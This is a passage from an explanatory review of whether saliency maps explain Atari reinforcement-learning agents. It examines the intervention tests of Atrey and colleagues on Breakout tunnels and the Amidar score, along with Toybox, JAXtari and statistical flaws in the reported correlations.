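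Their copies run the original cartridges, so the memory is still unlabelled, but the copies also provide gradients. A researcher can use the gradients to measure how a pixel on the screen depends on any byte of the program or memory, and then check the result against a machine whose workings are fully known.

In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere because the cannon's position is a whole number and doesn't change smoothly. A saliency map based on that gradient would show no effect from the joystick. When Maier and colleagues replaced the whole-number position with a smooth approximation, the gradient for moving right fell entirely on the cannon. They haven't yet compared saliency methods in this way or studied a trained agent.

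JAXtari is more like Toybox. Delfosse and colleagues rewrote 45 games in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing, so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. An agent can train on 100 million steps of screen images in under an hour. Researchers can edit the state between steps, as in Toybox, and can also replace rules, rewards and artwork. They can now change the ladders in Kangaroo, for example.

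The evidence for JAXtari's fidelity covers more games than the evidence for Toybox's, but there is less of it for each game. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 games in both JAXtari and ALE, with three seeds each. They report similar learning curves and final scores "in the same order of magnitude", so the scores could still differ several-fold. They also had language models compare the code with the original manuals and had people play the two versions side by side. The 15 games include Breakout but not Amidar.

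JAXtari comes with eight ready-made changes to Breakout, such as a wider paddle and a ball that drifts to the right, but none of them rearranges the bricks. It has no ready-made changes to Amidar. Researchers who wanted to repeat Atrey and colleagues' tests on either game would have to write the edits themselves. So far, JAXtari's makers have used the changes to measure how far agents' scores fall, not to test saliency maps.

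However, one of the ready-made changes for Enduro forces the weather to dawn, which is most of what a researcher would need to test Yang and colleagues' claim.

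## How does changing the game test a claim drawn from a saliency map?

An edited frame can test a claim only if the claim predicts something about that frame. Moving a tunnel in Breakout and recomputing the saliency map is easy with Toybox, but the new map means little until the researcher knows what to expect from an agent that does aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues get from a loose claim to a prediction, and then test it, in five steps:

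1. Watch several episodes along with their saliency maps, and note a pattern that seems to explain how the agent plays.
2. Rewrite the explanation in a fixed form that names the salient concept, what the agent has learned about it, and the behaviour that results.
3. Choose a change to the game state that bears on the concept, and work out what should happen if the claim is true.
4. Make the change, redraw the screen, and compute Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency maps for the new frame.
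5. Compare the concept's salience before and after the change and, in some tests, how well the agent plays.

They warn that repeated changes would not work well on agents with a recurrent memory, such as those of Greydanus and colleagues, because these agents carry over information from before each change.

### Where the change enters

An Atari agent's behaviour comes at the end of a causal chain:

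game state → pixels → logits → action → behaviour

A rendering function, $F$, draws the pixels from the game state, and the network turns the pixels into logits. Behaviour is a sequence of actions, each of which changes the game state and starts the process again.

An intervention sets one item in the chain from outside, and its effects pass only to later items. A saliency method intervenes on the pixels, so the game state doesn't change. Atrey and colleagues instead intervene on the game state and use $F$ to render the new pixels.

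In ordinary play, $F$ produces every frame the agent receives. Blurring changes the pixels directly, so it can produce frames that $F$ never would. Atrey and colleagues write that the network's function "may not be well-defined" on such images. The network still produces logits for any grid of numbers, but training has never corrected its logits for images like these. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where deleting or blurring pixels often produces images unlike the training data, and the predictions then have little to do with what is in the image.

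Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that most scores of this general type are not causal effects without extra assumptions. That seems too strong for perturbation saliency. Blurring a patch and rerunning the network is an experiment, and the change in the logits is an effect of the blur. But people usually want to know what would change if the ball were somewhere else, and blurring doesn't measure that.

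Editing the game state can also produce a frame unfamiliar to the agent. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguish three kinds of state: those an agent meets in its own play, those it could meet by playing differently, and "unreachable" states, which are valid but which no way of playing would produce. A Breakout wall shifted a few pixels sideways is unreachable because bricks never move. The program can draw it, but the agent has never encountered it.

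### Three kinds of change

Atrey and colleagues classify changes by which of three things they alter: the pixels, the game state, and the semantic concepts the claim is about.

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concepts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | change | change | same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
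| Fat-hand | change | change | change | Teleporting the player to a new position |

If the concept is a tunnel in Breakout, blurring the bricks beside it is a distortion. Sliding the whole wall sideways preserves the semantics, since the tunnel is still there and has the same shape. Sliding the wall and accidentally filling part of the tunnel would be a fat-hand change. If the salience then fell, nobody could tell whether the move or the filling was responsible. The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causal modelling, where it describes an intervention that unintentionally changes other relevant things.

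An edit's class depends on the concept being tested. Sliding the wall preserves "a tunnel" but not "a tunnel above the paddle", and aiming depends on where the ball and paddle are. So the edit is better suited to testing whether the agent recognises tunnels than whether it aims at them. Atrey and colleagues partly address this with further versions in which the ball and paddle move too.

The scheme also has no good category for deliberate changes to a concept. If a researcher moves an enemy towards the player to test whether distance matters, all three things change, so the move would count as a fat-hand change in the table. But the researcher intends to change the distance, so the concern is whether anything else relevant changes too.

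### Writing the claim down

The fixed form for claims has three slots:

*X* is salient, so the agent has learned *R*, which results in *B*.

*X* is a set of concepts a person could pick out on the screen. *R* is a representation, meaning something the network has learned to compute from the pixels. *B* is behaviour over many frames.

In this form, "the agent has learned to aim at tunnels" becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which results in it moving the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel." This version is better because it includes a behavior that a researcher can watch for.

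The same form works for other games. One claim in Atrey and colleagues' survey is that a Freeway agent "correctly ignores" a line of distant cars and focuses on more dangerous ones nearby. Rewritten in this form, the claim might be that nearby cars are salient, so the agent has learned to tell near cars from far ones and therefore waits only for the near ones. To test this, one could add a car close to the chicken in some trials and far from it in others, and count how often the agent waits in each case.

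Stating a claim this way doesn't by itself make it falsifiable, though Atrey and colleagues say it does. For example, "The diver is salient, so the agent has learned to misunderstand it as an enemy, which results in shooting at it" fills all three slots, but *R* is as vague as before. The word "so" (an arrow in the original) also needs care, because several representations could produce the same salience.

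### Measuring an object's salience

To compare maps, Atrey and colleagues define the salience of an object $x$ as the average saliency in a box $B_x$ around it:

$$\bar S(x) = \frac{1}{|B_x|}\sum_{(i,j)\in B_x} S(i,j)$$

Here $S(i,j)$ is the saliency at pixel $(i,j)$ and $|B_x|$ is the number of pixels in the box. Each box is centred on its object, using the object's centre from Toybox. The boxes for Amidar's enemies are 7 by 7 pixels, and the box for its score is 25 by 15.

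The average depends heavily on the size of the box. If nine pixels have a saliency of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.18 in the smaller box and 0.024 in the larger one. So it is reasonable to compare the saliency of the score before and after a change, but not with the saliency of an enemy.

Another problem with perturbation saliency is that its blur spreads well beyond a single pixel. When an enemy is right next to the player, blurring the enemy also blurs part of the player, so the enemy's box picks up some of the player's salience. This could make nearby enemies look more important than they are.

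A tunnel is awkward to measure because it is a gap and has no centre in the game's list of objects. Covering an empty gap with the background colour also changes nothing, so the tunnel's object saliency score would be zero however much the agent depended on it. The map can only show the salience of the bricks around the tunnel.

### The invariance premise

The tunnel test is based on the assumption that if a change preserves a concept, the concept's salience should stay about the same. Atrey and colleagues justify this by saying that the learned representation is static and that learned policies "should be semantically invariant" when the game changes.

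The first reason is that the network's weights are fixed after training. This is true, but it only guarantees that the same frame always gives the same map. Predicting the map for a different frame also depends on the second reason, that the agent treats the old and new frames alike, which may be false.

The premise is exactly right for an agent that plays a mirrored game in a perfectly mirrored way, so that its logits for left and right swap. The new saliency map is then the mirror image of the old one. Region A in the earlier example had a perturbation saliency of 0.52, because blurring it changed the logits for left, stay and right by 0.2, 0 and −1.0. On the mirrored frame, the changes are −1.0, 0 and 0.2, which also gives 0.52.

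Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, prove related results for models whose output doesn't change at all when, for example, the image shifts sideways. For gradient maps the argument takes one line. Let $T$ be a matrix that moves the pixels around, and suppose $f(Tx) = f(x)$ for every image $x$. Differentiating both sides gives

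$$\nabla f(Tx) = T\,\nabla f(x)$$

so the map moves with the image. Maps based on covering or replacing pixels behave in the same way, as long as the replacement itself is unaffected by the move.

If only the bricks slide, an agent that aims at tunnels should act differently because the tunnel has moved. Its logits and saliency map could both change for good reasons. Even for an ideal agent, then, the salience is not guaranteed to be "nearly invariant", although Atrey and colleagues expected it to be.

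### Do real agents treat left and right alike?

When a brick pattern moves sideways, the response of the network's convolutional layers moves with it, at least approximately. This doesn't necessarily hold for mirroring, since a filter that detects left edges may not detect right edges. The fully connected layer that follows, however, has a separate weight for every location. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) points out that such layers can use an object's absolute position. The agent can therefore learn one thing about a gap on the left and something else, or nothing, about the same gap on the right.

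*Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (Biscione and Bowers, 2021) found that how well an image classifier recognises a moved object depends largely on where such objects appeared during training. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on small pictures that always appeared at the left of a large black canvas, then moved the same pictures elsewhere. All the networks reached at least 95% accuracy at the original location. Most of those with no earlier training did much worse after even a short move, and two of them dropped to chance. But networks that had first trained on pictures in many places could often recognise new ones wherever they appeared.

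Atari agents can be just as fragile. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained a Breakout agent that scored 302 points. When they added one brick-sized rectangle, which doesn't affect play, to the background, the agent scored 3. With three other changes to the background, it scored 0, 2 and 0.

Blüml and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders one or three pixels to the right without retraining the agents. This change is more like sliding the bricks.

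| Agent | Original | Moved 1 pixel | Moved 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |

DQN lost 89% of its score after a move of three pixels. PPO lost 18% and IMPALA lost 28%, although IMPALA's scores varied so much that its drop may be due to chance. So a researcher can't assume that an agent has or lacks this sort of invariance.

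The most awkward evidence comes from Witty and colleagues, because they included Atrey and Jensen. A year before the saliency paper, they tested a DQN agent trained on Amidar by filling in a single line segment at the start of the game. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by a factor of ten. When they filled in several segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still. They called its policy "exceptionally brittle". It is odd that the later paper's premise is the opposite, though its experiments used a different kind of agent.

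Even an agent that treats left and right alike could fail the test. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained image and heartbeat classifiers that had a location-specific layer, and randomly shifted the training examples to teach the classifiers to ignore position. The outputs became almost invariant to shifts, but the saliency maps still didn't move properly with the input. This can happen because two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. For example, $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, while the slope of $x$ is always 1. Jacobian maps are the most vulnerable to this problem because they plot slopes.

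### A true claim that fails the test

Consider a miniature Breakout with a wall five columns wide. The agent chooses whether to hit the ball left, straight or right. Its early layers work out whether each column is open all the way through, with $t_j = 1$ if column $j$ is open and 0 if it isn't. The last layer has a separate weight for each column:

$$z_{\text{left}} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j t_j, \qquad z_{\text{straight}} = 1, \qquad z_{\text{right}} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} v_j t_j$$

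Suppose that during training a tunnel opens only in column 1, on the far left. Training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so $w_1$ can grow, say to 3. The inputs from the other four columns are always 0, so their weights keep their starting values, which we can take to be 0. The weight $v_1$ could change, but nothing pushes it to grow, so we can set it to 0 as well.

Without a tunnel, the logits are 0, 1 and 0, and the agent hits the ball left 21% of the time. With a tunnel in column 1, the logits are 3, 1 and 0, and it hits left 84% of the time. Filling the tunnel brings this back to 21%. In every game this agent normally plays, it recognises the tunnel and aims at it. The tunnel is also salient. Filling it changes one logit by 3, which gives a saliency of $\tfrac12 \times 3^2 = 4.5$.

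If we move the tunnel to column 5, the logits are 0, 1 and 0 with or without it, so its salience is zero. The claim fails the test, even though it is true of ordinary play.

Two other agents are useful for comparison with this one. One has learned to aim at an open column anywhere. The other hits the ball left whenever the bottom brick of column 1 is missing, even if the bricks above it are still there. In ordinary play with a tunnel open, all three agents do the same thing, and filling the whole tunnel gives each a saliency of 4.5.

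| What the agent responds to | Tunnel in column 1 | Same tunnel, plugged at the top | Tunnel moved to column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any open column | 84% left | 21% left | 84% right |
| Column 1 being open | 84% left | 21% left | 21% right |
| Bottom brick of column 1 missing | 84% left | 84% left | 21% right |

Only the last agent doesn't respond to tunnels at all. It and the agent that aims only at tunnels on the left both fail when the tunnel is moved, but plugging the tunnel where it stands distinguishes them. Plugging would also reveal an agent that responds to a missing bottom brick in any column. That agent would pass the moving test even though it can't tell a tunnel from a dent.

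Whether the moving test is fair therefore depends on what the claim means. If saying that an agent "has learned to aim at tunnels" means any tunnel, then a failure on the right side of the screen is a counterexample. Atrey and colleagues seem to read the claim this way when they conclude that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels". But if the claim is about how the agent behaves in its usual games, the test is too strict.

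The premise is more plausible for agents with more varied training. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that training on many states where the same action is best makes a policy more likely to ignore irrelevant differences between them, such as the background colour. Witty and colleagues found something similar in Amidar, where an agent that began each training game with 50 random actions earned nearly twice as much reward in the altered games as one that didn't. An agent that had seen tunnels all over the wall in training would be a better subject for the moving test.

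### The score and enemy tests work differently

Only the tunnel test uses the invariance premise. In the score test, Atrey and colleagues changed the number displayed in Amidar and checked whether its salience changed along with the agent's reward. In the enemy test, they moved enemies closer to the player or farther away and checked whether salience rose as the distance shrank. Steady salience would support the claim in the tunnel test, but it counts against the explanation in these two tests because the researchers changed something that is supposed to matter.

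## Does saliency on the Breakout tunnel show that the agent aims at it?

The first report of the tunnel strategy did not use a saliency map. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the Q-value of each action and usually takes the action with the highest, on 49 Atari games. They wrote in a parenthesis that in Breakout "the agent learns the optimal strategy" of digging a tunnel around the side of the wall and sending the ball through it to destroy bricks from behind. Their evidence was a video of the agent at different stages of training. Google Research's blog post about the work, *From Pixels to Actions*, gave the tunnel as an example of DQN's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies".

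Mnih and colleagues also plotted the agent's estimate of the state value during a stretch of play. It was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 just before the ball broke through, and more than 23 afterwards. So the network had learned to predict more reward soon when a tunnel was nearly finished. But the estimate could rise in the same way for an agent that was about to break through by accident.

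During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1, so the agent got the same reward for every brick. The rear bricks' higher point values therefore can't be why it dug tunnels. A tunnel still brings the agent reward quickly because the ball hits bricks in rapid succession behind the wall.

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy and colleagues recorded 120,000 game states from another DQN agent and grouped those that the network represented in similar ways. In three of the groups, the agent was digging a tunnel on the left of the screen. Once play entered these groups, it stayed in them until the tunnel was open, and the value estimate rose as fewer bricks remained in the way.

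Greydanus and colleagues then made saliency maps of an agent digging a tunnel, and reported the "tunneling mode" described earlier. They were fairly careful in their paper, writing that it was unclear how agents learn and represent tunnelling. They took the bright upper left corner of the map as a sign that the agent had learned the value of tunnels. In a blog post, Greydanus (2017) went further and wrote that the agent had learned "to direct the ball towards" a tunnel to maximise its score.

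However, the bright patch was in the critic's map, while the actor's map, which concerns the choice of action, came to highlight the ball and paddle. Even taken at face value, these maps are better evidence that the agent expects points from a tunnel than that it aims at one.

### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues tested the stronger claim, which they call Hypothesis 1. In the fixed form given earlier, it ends with the agent moving the paddle to hit the ball towards a partly complete tunnel.

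They began with an ordinary frame in which the perturbation map was bright on the missing section of bricks, then made two mirrored versions. In one, they reflected only the bricks, which moved the tunnel to the other side but left the ball and paddle where they were. As explained earlier, that alone could change the map for a good reason. In the other, they also reflected the ball and paddle, which kept all three in the same arrangement.

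An agent that played the mirrored game in a mirrored way would produce a mirrored map for the second version, but this agent's map was not mirrored. In both versions, the pattern and strength of the saliency around the tunnel differed from the original. Atrey and colleagues concluded that neither the tunnel's presence nor its position relative to the ball and paddle caused the bright patch in the original frame.

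Next they slid the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right of the screen, so the tunnel's saliency might have depended on its position relative to the paddle. To check this, they made another version with the ball and paddle on the far left. They print the maps for this version but don't discuss it separately, and the caption only repeats that the saliency around the tunnel was not symmetric.

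They concluded that tunnels and salience "appear to be confounded by location", or at least that the link between them depends heavily on location. If location is a confounder, the agent digs in a certain part of the wall and its output is also sensitive to that part, but the tunnel doesn't cause the salience. If the link merely depends on location, the tunnel does cause the salience, but only in some places, as with the miniature agent that aimed only at tunnels in column 1.

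Putting the missing bricks back would distinguish these explanations, but moving the tunnel can't, because the salience would change under both. If the patch stays bright over a solid wall, its location is enough to explain the salience. If the patch fades, the tunnel matters, at least in that place. Atrey and colleagues don't report putting the bricks back.

### How strong is the saliency test?

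Atrey and colleagues' evidence on the Breakout tunnel is thin compared with their later tests on Amidar. They compared a handful of maps by eye, all from one trained agent. They define an object's salience as the average saliency within a box, but they don't report these averages for the tunnel or how much its salience normally varies from frame to frame. They also report no Breakout results for Jacobian or object saliency.

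Sliding the wall to the right may also have created a second tunnel. The bricks fill the whole width of the playing area, so moving them all should leave a gap at the left edge. Atrey and colleagues don't explain what they did at the ends of the wall. The mirrored versions avoid this problem because a reflected wall still fills the space.

It would also help to know how much of the change was in the critic's map. Their maps show the actor's and the critic's saliency in different colours, but the discussion doesn't separate the two. A critic's estimate should depend on how well its own agent plays. If an agent is good at getting the ball through a tunnel on the left but bad at doing so on the right, a tunnel on the right is worth less to that agent, and a critic that gave it less weight would be correct.

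The biggest gap is that the test doesn't cover the last part of Hypothesis 1, which is about where the agent hits the ball. Atrey, Clary and Jensen measured only salience, and the code they released, *saliency maps*, seems unsuited to measuring where the agent hits the ball. According to its instructions, a user first records the agent's actions in an ordinary game, then supplies that recording when making a saliency video of an altered one. If the altered game replays those actions, the paddle moves as it did before, regardless of how the agent would have responded to the new wall.

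### Giving the agent a nearly finished tunnel

Tosch and colleagues had already run a more direct test while developing Toybox. They reasoned that an agent that aims at tunnels should quickly finish one that is almost complete. For each brick in the wall, they removed the rest of its column and counted the steps until the agent hit that brick.

Tosch and colleagues used a different agent from the one in the saliency study. They trained it for 50 million steps with PPO, another actor-critic algorithm. It was a strong player, averaging 777 points in the ordinary game, where two full levels are worth 864. They ran 30 trials per board and gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play, according to their 2018 account of the experiment.

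The median time to hit the remaining brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps, or about 1 to 27 seconds at the usual four frames per step. The agent was very fast in one central column, and somewhat slower in the column to its left and for some bricks in the upper left. Bricks elsewhere in the wall all took about the same time.

Tosch and colleagues expected the times to be symmetric along one or both axes if the agent could build tunnels. Left-right symmetry is a reasonable expectation, but top-bottom symmetry isn't, because even an excellent player would probably take longer to hit a brick in the top row than one in the bottom row. The ball can hit a bottom-row brick directly from below, but to reach one in the top row it has to travel up a shaft one brick wide without hitting the sides.

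The uneven times across columns are harder to reconcile with the agent aiming at the tunnel. A nearly complete tunnel offers the same reward in any column, but this agent reached it quickly only near the centre. Tosch and colleagues watched the games and saw their agents hit the ball to predictable places regardless of the wall's layout, so the fast column was probably just where this agent usually sent the ball.

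They trained a second agent for only 10 million steps, and it also tunnelled mostly in one place, but on the right side of the screen. In 2018 they described the two agents as "only good at making one specific tunnel".

Tosch and colleagues also tried a harder version, with a single brick left on the whole board. The median times again ran up to 400 steps, with no obvious pattern across the wall. The agent with more training did clear many more of the bricks quickly, but they took the results to suggest that neither agent was particularly good at aiming at a last brick.

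The tunnel test's main omission is a baseline. To show that the agent ignores the layout, one would count how often the ball hits each column when the wall is intact, and again when that column is nearly open. If the counts match, the gap doesn't affect where the ball goes. Tosch and colleagues' remark about predictable places implies that the counts would match, but it is an impression from watching, and they give no counts.

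### Changing the launch angle

An agent that always sends the ball to the same place might have memorised a series of moves, which Tosch and colleagues listed as a possible explanation in 2018. In another test relevant to this, they launched the ball at 72 angles, 5 degrees apart, and recorded how many points the agent scored before it lost a life.

The agent's scores varied a lot, but for every launch angle at which scoring was possible, it cleared the whole level in at least one of 30 trials. It couldn't score from a horizontal launch, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever. Some of the tested angles may never have occurred in training. An agent that repeated a fixed series of moves would miss many of these balls, so this one must adjust to where the ball is going.

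Memorisation was not very likely in this version of Breakout. Tosch and colleagues, who built it for Toybox, note that it has random elements, although Atrey and colleagues call Breakout deterministic.

The agent had more trouble with vertical launches. It sometimes kept the ball in the centre of the board, repeatedly hitting it with the middle of the paddle without making progress. Hitting the ball slightly off-centre would have been enough to break the loop. Zahavy and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their DQN agent: when few bricks were left, the ball repeated a fixed path that missed them all. Both agents were good at keeping the ball in play, but neither seems to have been aiming at a particular brick at those moments.

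### Which version of the claim survives?

The near-complete tunnel test is good evidence that the PPO agent doesn't aim at tunnels, if aiming at tunnels means looking for an opening anywhere in the wall and sending the ball there. The saliency test suggests the same about the A2C agent, but it is weaker evidence because salience can change even for an agent that does aim at every tunnel, as the previous section explained.

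One agent's result also may not apply to another. The claim in the title of *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) is a reason for caution. The paper includes a comparison of DQN and PPO networks on Pong screens flipped top to bottom.

What the agents do have in common is that each seems to favour a particular part of the wall:

| Agent | Favoured place | Evidence |
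|---|---|---|
| DQN, Mnih and colleagues | One side | Video of play |
| DQN, Zahavy and colleagues | Left | Groups of similar game states |
| A3C, Greydanus and colleagues | Far left | Critic's saliency map |
| PPO, 10 million steps, Tosch and colleagues | Right | Time to hit the remaining brick |
| PPO, 50 million steps, Tosch and colleagues | Centre | Time to hit the remaining brick |

Watching ordinary games can't show whether an agent aims at the tunnel. If it nearly always digs at the far left, aiming at the tunnel and aiming at the far left would produce the same shots.

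The agent may still recognise a tunnel in its usual place and aim at it there, but neither study tested this narrower claim. The PPO agent quickly finished tunnels in its central column, but it would have done so whether it recognised the gap or was sending the ball there anyway.

The simpler explanation is that the agent tends to send the ball to one part of the wall, and the tunnel is a by-product. Repeated hits there eventually make a hole, and once the ball gets behind the wall, rewards come quickly. Training would reinforce the shots that led to this, even if the network never represented a tunnel. The agent would probably still be aiming in some sense, since it has to place the paddle well to keep hitting the same spot, but it would be aiming at that spot rather than at a tunnel.

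Trained agents do dig tunnels and benefit from them, as Mnih and colleagues reported. The experiments cast doubt only on the idea that the agents do this by finding openings and choosing to exploit them.

### Other tests on altered boards

An earlier experiment shows why a failure on an altered board needs careful interpretation. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained an A3C agent on their own version of Breakout, then changed the game without retraining the agent. One variation put a wall in the middle of the screen, so the agent had to aim around it to reach the bricks. Another only raised the paddle by a few pixels.

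The agent handled the changes badly, and the small shift of the paddle was enough to confuse it. That shift doesn't call for a new strategy. If the only result had been a low score with the middle wall, one might have concluded that the agent couldn't aim, when it might simply have been thrown by an unfamiliar screen. (It had also trained on only 200,000 frames, far fewer than the agents in the Toybox studies.)

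The same worry applies to the near-complete tunnels, which look different from most boards in play, but it is less serious there because the PPO agent evidently kept returning the ball and quickly reached its favourite column. Gamrian and Goldberg's agent, by contrast, could hardly score after they added one rectangle to the background.

Nobody appears to have published another test of tunnelling on a rearranged wall since Atrey and colleagues' paper. Blüml and colleagues list Breakout variations that make the ball drift sideways, add upward or downward gravity, or change the colours of the bricks, paddle and ball, but none moves a brick. Beylier and colleagues found that their DQN agents' saliency maps concentrate strongly on the bricks in Breakout, but that doesn't show where the agents aim.

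A small experiment could test the narrower claim. An experimenter would find where a single agent usually digs, then compare three boards: one with the tunnel open, one with a single brick plugging it at the top, and one with the whole column filled in. On each board, the experimenter would measure the salience of that part of the wall, then let the agent play and record where the ball next hits. If the agent aims at its usual tunnel, the ball should go there more often when the tunnel is open than when the column is full.

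## Does saliency on the Amidar score show how the agent uses it?

Atrey and colleagues found that the saliency maps for Amidar highlighted the player's yellow figure in almost every frame, but the displayed score, which a human player could ignore, was often just as bright. They suggested that the agent may have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or that it may have built a lookup table from scores to actions, which could work because Amidar is deterministic.

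They summarised both explanations as Hypothesis 2: the score is salient, so the agent has learned to use it as a guide for traversing the board, and therefore successfully follows similar paths from game to game. This fits the second explanation much better than the first, because knowing that a higher score goes with more reward doesn't help an agent decide which way to turn.

### What use is the score to an agent?

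The lookup table is more plausible than it sounds. Tosch and colleagues confirmed that Amidar has no random elements in either Toybox or ALE. They also found that a trained agent's score varied little between games, as we would expect if the agent follows the same route each time.

The agent has no memory beyond the last few frames, so it can't track how long it has been playing. But the score never goes down, and on a familiar route each value comes up at about the same place and time. Suppose an agent usually reaches a junction with 40 points, when an enemy is coming from the left, and returns to it with 95 points, when the left is clear. Going right at 40 and left at 95 would then be a good rule. The coloured lines and the enemies provide the same information, but spread over the whole screen, while the digits are always in one place.

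The score can help the critic predict future reward, which depends partly on how much of the board is left to colour. Mott and colleagues made a similar point when they found that their agent's attention fell on the score. The actor and the critic share most of their network, so training the critic could make the shared layers sensitive to the digits. This could affect the agent's actions even if it doesn't improve them.

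*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) shows that a network trained to predict rewards in Atari games can easily exploit a displayed score. In Seaquest, the display changes as soon as the player scores, so a network can detect a reward from the change in the pixels and "need not even understand the digits". In Breakout, the display changes one step too late for this to work. These networks don't choose actions, so they are more like the critic than the actor.

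### Four false scores

To test Hypothesis 2, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways while the agent played:

| Edit | What the display does |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps |
| Random varying | Changes to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps |
| Fixed | Shows one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Decremented | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every time step |

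All four changes break the usual link between the score and the state of the board. The first two, which Atrey and colleagues call "non-ordered", also make the score jump around.

If the decremented score falls by 10.5 points per step on average, it reaches zero after about 286 steps. The paper doesn't explain what the display shows after that.

They measured the first 1,000 time steps of each game, a little over a minute of play at the usual four frames per step. At each step they recorded the agent's reward and the average saliency in a 25-by-15-pixel box around the score, then averaged both over 50 samples. If the agent died early, they kept its reward at the last value and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps.

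### Reward changed more than salience

All four edits changed how the agent's total reward built up, usually because the agent died early. Atrey and colleagues single out the two non-ordered edits as degrading performance. They plot the rewards but don't report how large the drops were.

The score's salience, however, followed its original course "very closely" under all four edits. The researchers concluded that salience underdetermines behaviour, meaning that the same salience on the score can accompany quite different play.

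One detail of this account is puzzling. The paper also says that the salience patterns are similar for the original, fixed and decremented scores, "while the non-ordered score interventions result in degraded performance". This could mean that salience did change somewhat under the non-ordered edits. If so, it changed in the two cases where the agent played worst, which would weaken the paper's conclusion.

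Second, early deaths should have lowered the average salience, because salience was counted as zero after a death. If a third of the edited games had ended by step 600 and none of the originals had, the edited games' average at that step would be a third lower, all else being equal. For the curves to stay close, either the edited games must have had few extra deaths, or salience must have risen in those still running.

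### The correlations

Atrey and colleagues also looked for a relationship between the changes in reward and the changes in salience. For each time step $t$, they subtracted the original values from the edited ones:

$$\Delta R_t = R_t^{\text{edited}} - R_t^{\text{original}}, \qquad \Delta S_t = S_t^{\text{edited}} - S_t^{\text{original}}$$

They then computed Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, between the two differences. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The table gives $r$ for each edit and saliency method, with the p-value in brackets. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong if the two differences were uncorrelated, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

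| Edit | Object | Perturbation | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | 0.274 (1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸) | −0.10 (0.0015) | 0.149 (2.3 × 10⁻⁶) |
| Random varying | 0.142 (7.0 × 10⁻⁶) | −0.02 (0.49) | 0.281 (1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹) |
| Fixed | 0.041 (0.20) | −0.02 (0.44) | 0.286 (2.5 × 10⁻²⁰) |
| Decremented | 0.119 (0.00015) | −0.09 (0.0067) | 0.261 (5.3 × 10⁻¹⁷) |

The square of $r$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. The largest correlation is 0.286, and its square is 0.082, so salience accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in reward. Perturbation saliency accounts for at most 1%.

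The results also differ between methods. The fixed score has the weakest correlation for object saliency and the strongest for Jacobian saliency, while the correlations for perturbation saliency are all slightly negative.

### Are the correlations significant?

In their main text, Atrey and colleagues write that the object saliency correlations have "insignificant p-values for all but one intervention". But in their table, three of the four p-values are far below 0.05, and only the one for the fixed score is above it. They may have meant to write "significant", which would match the table. Across all three methods, nine of the 12 correlations are significant at the 0.05 level.

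However, these p-values are much too small. The standard test converts $r$ into a statistic $t$ that depends on the number of observations, $n$:

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.274$ and $n = 1{,}000$, $t$ is about 9.0, which gives almost exactly the published p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸. The other values fit too. So the test evidently treated the 1,000 time steps as independent observations.

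They are not independent. The screen changes little from one step to the next, and the total reward at each step includes all the reward from earlier steps. A common approximation for the effective number of observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the correlations between successive values of each quantity. Atrey and colleagues don't report these, but if both were 0.95, the 1,000 steps would be worth only about 51 independent observations, and the p-value for $r = 0.274$ would be about 0.05. If both were 0.99, they would be worth about 10, and the p-value would be about 0.44. So most of the correlations may be insignificant after all, but the published test can't show it.

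### Deaths can create a correlation or hide one

The rule for early deaths is a bigger problem than the p-values, because it affects the correlations themselves. In two imaginary experiments, the edit makes the agent die sooner but doesn't change the salience of the score while the agent is alive. The agent earns points at a steady rate in both.

In the first, every original game lasts the full 1,000 steps, and the edited games end at times spread evenly between steps 0 and 1,000. As more of the edited games end, their average salience falls steadily and the gap in total reward widens. The correlation between the difference in salience and the difference in reward is 0.97, entirely because dead agents are counted as having zero salience.

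In the second case, every original game ends at step 600 and every edited game at step 300. Salience differs between the two games only from step 300 to step 600, because after that it is zero in both. The gap in reward grows over the same 300 steps but persists for the remaining 400. The correlation is now −0.07.

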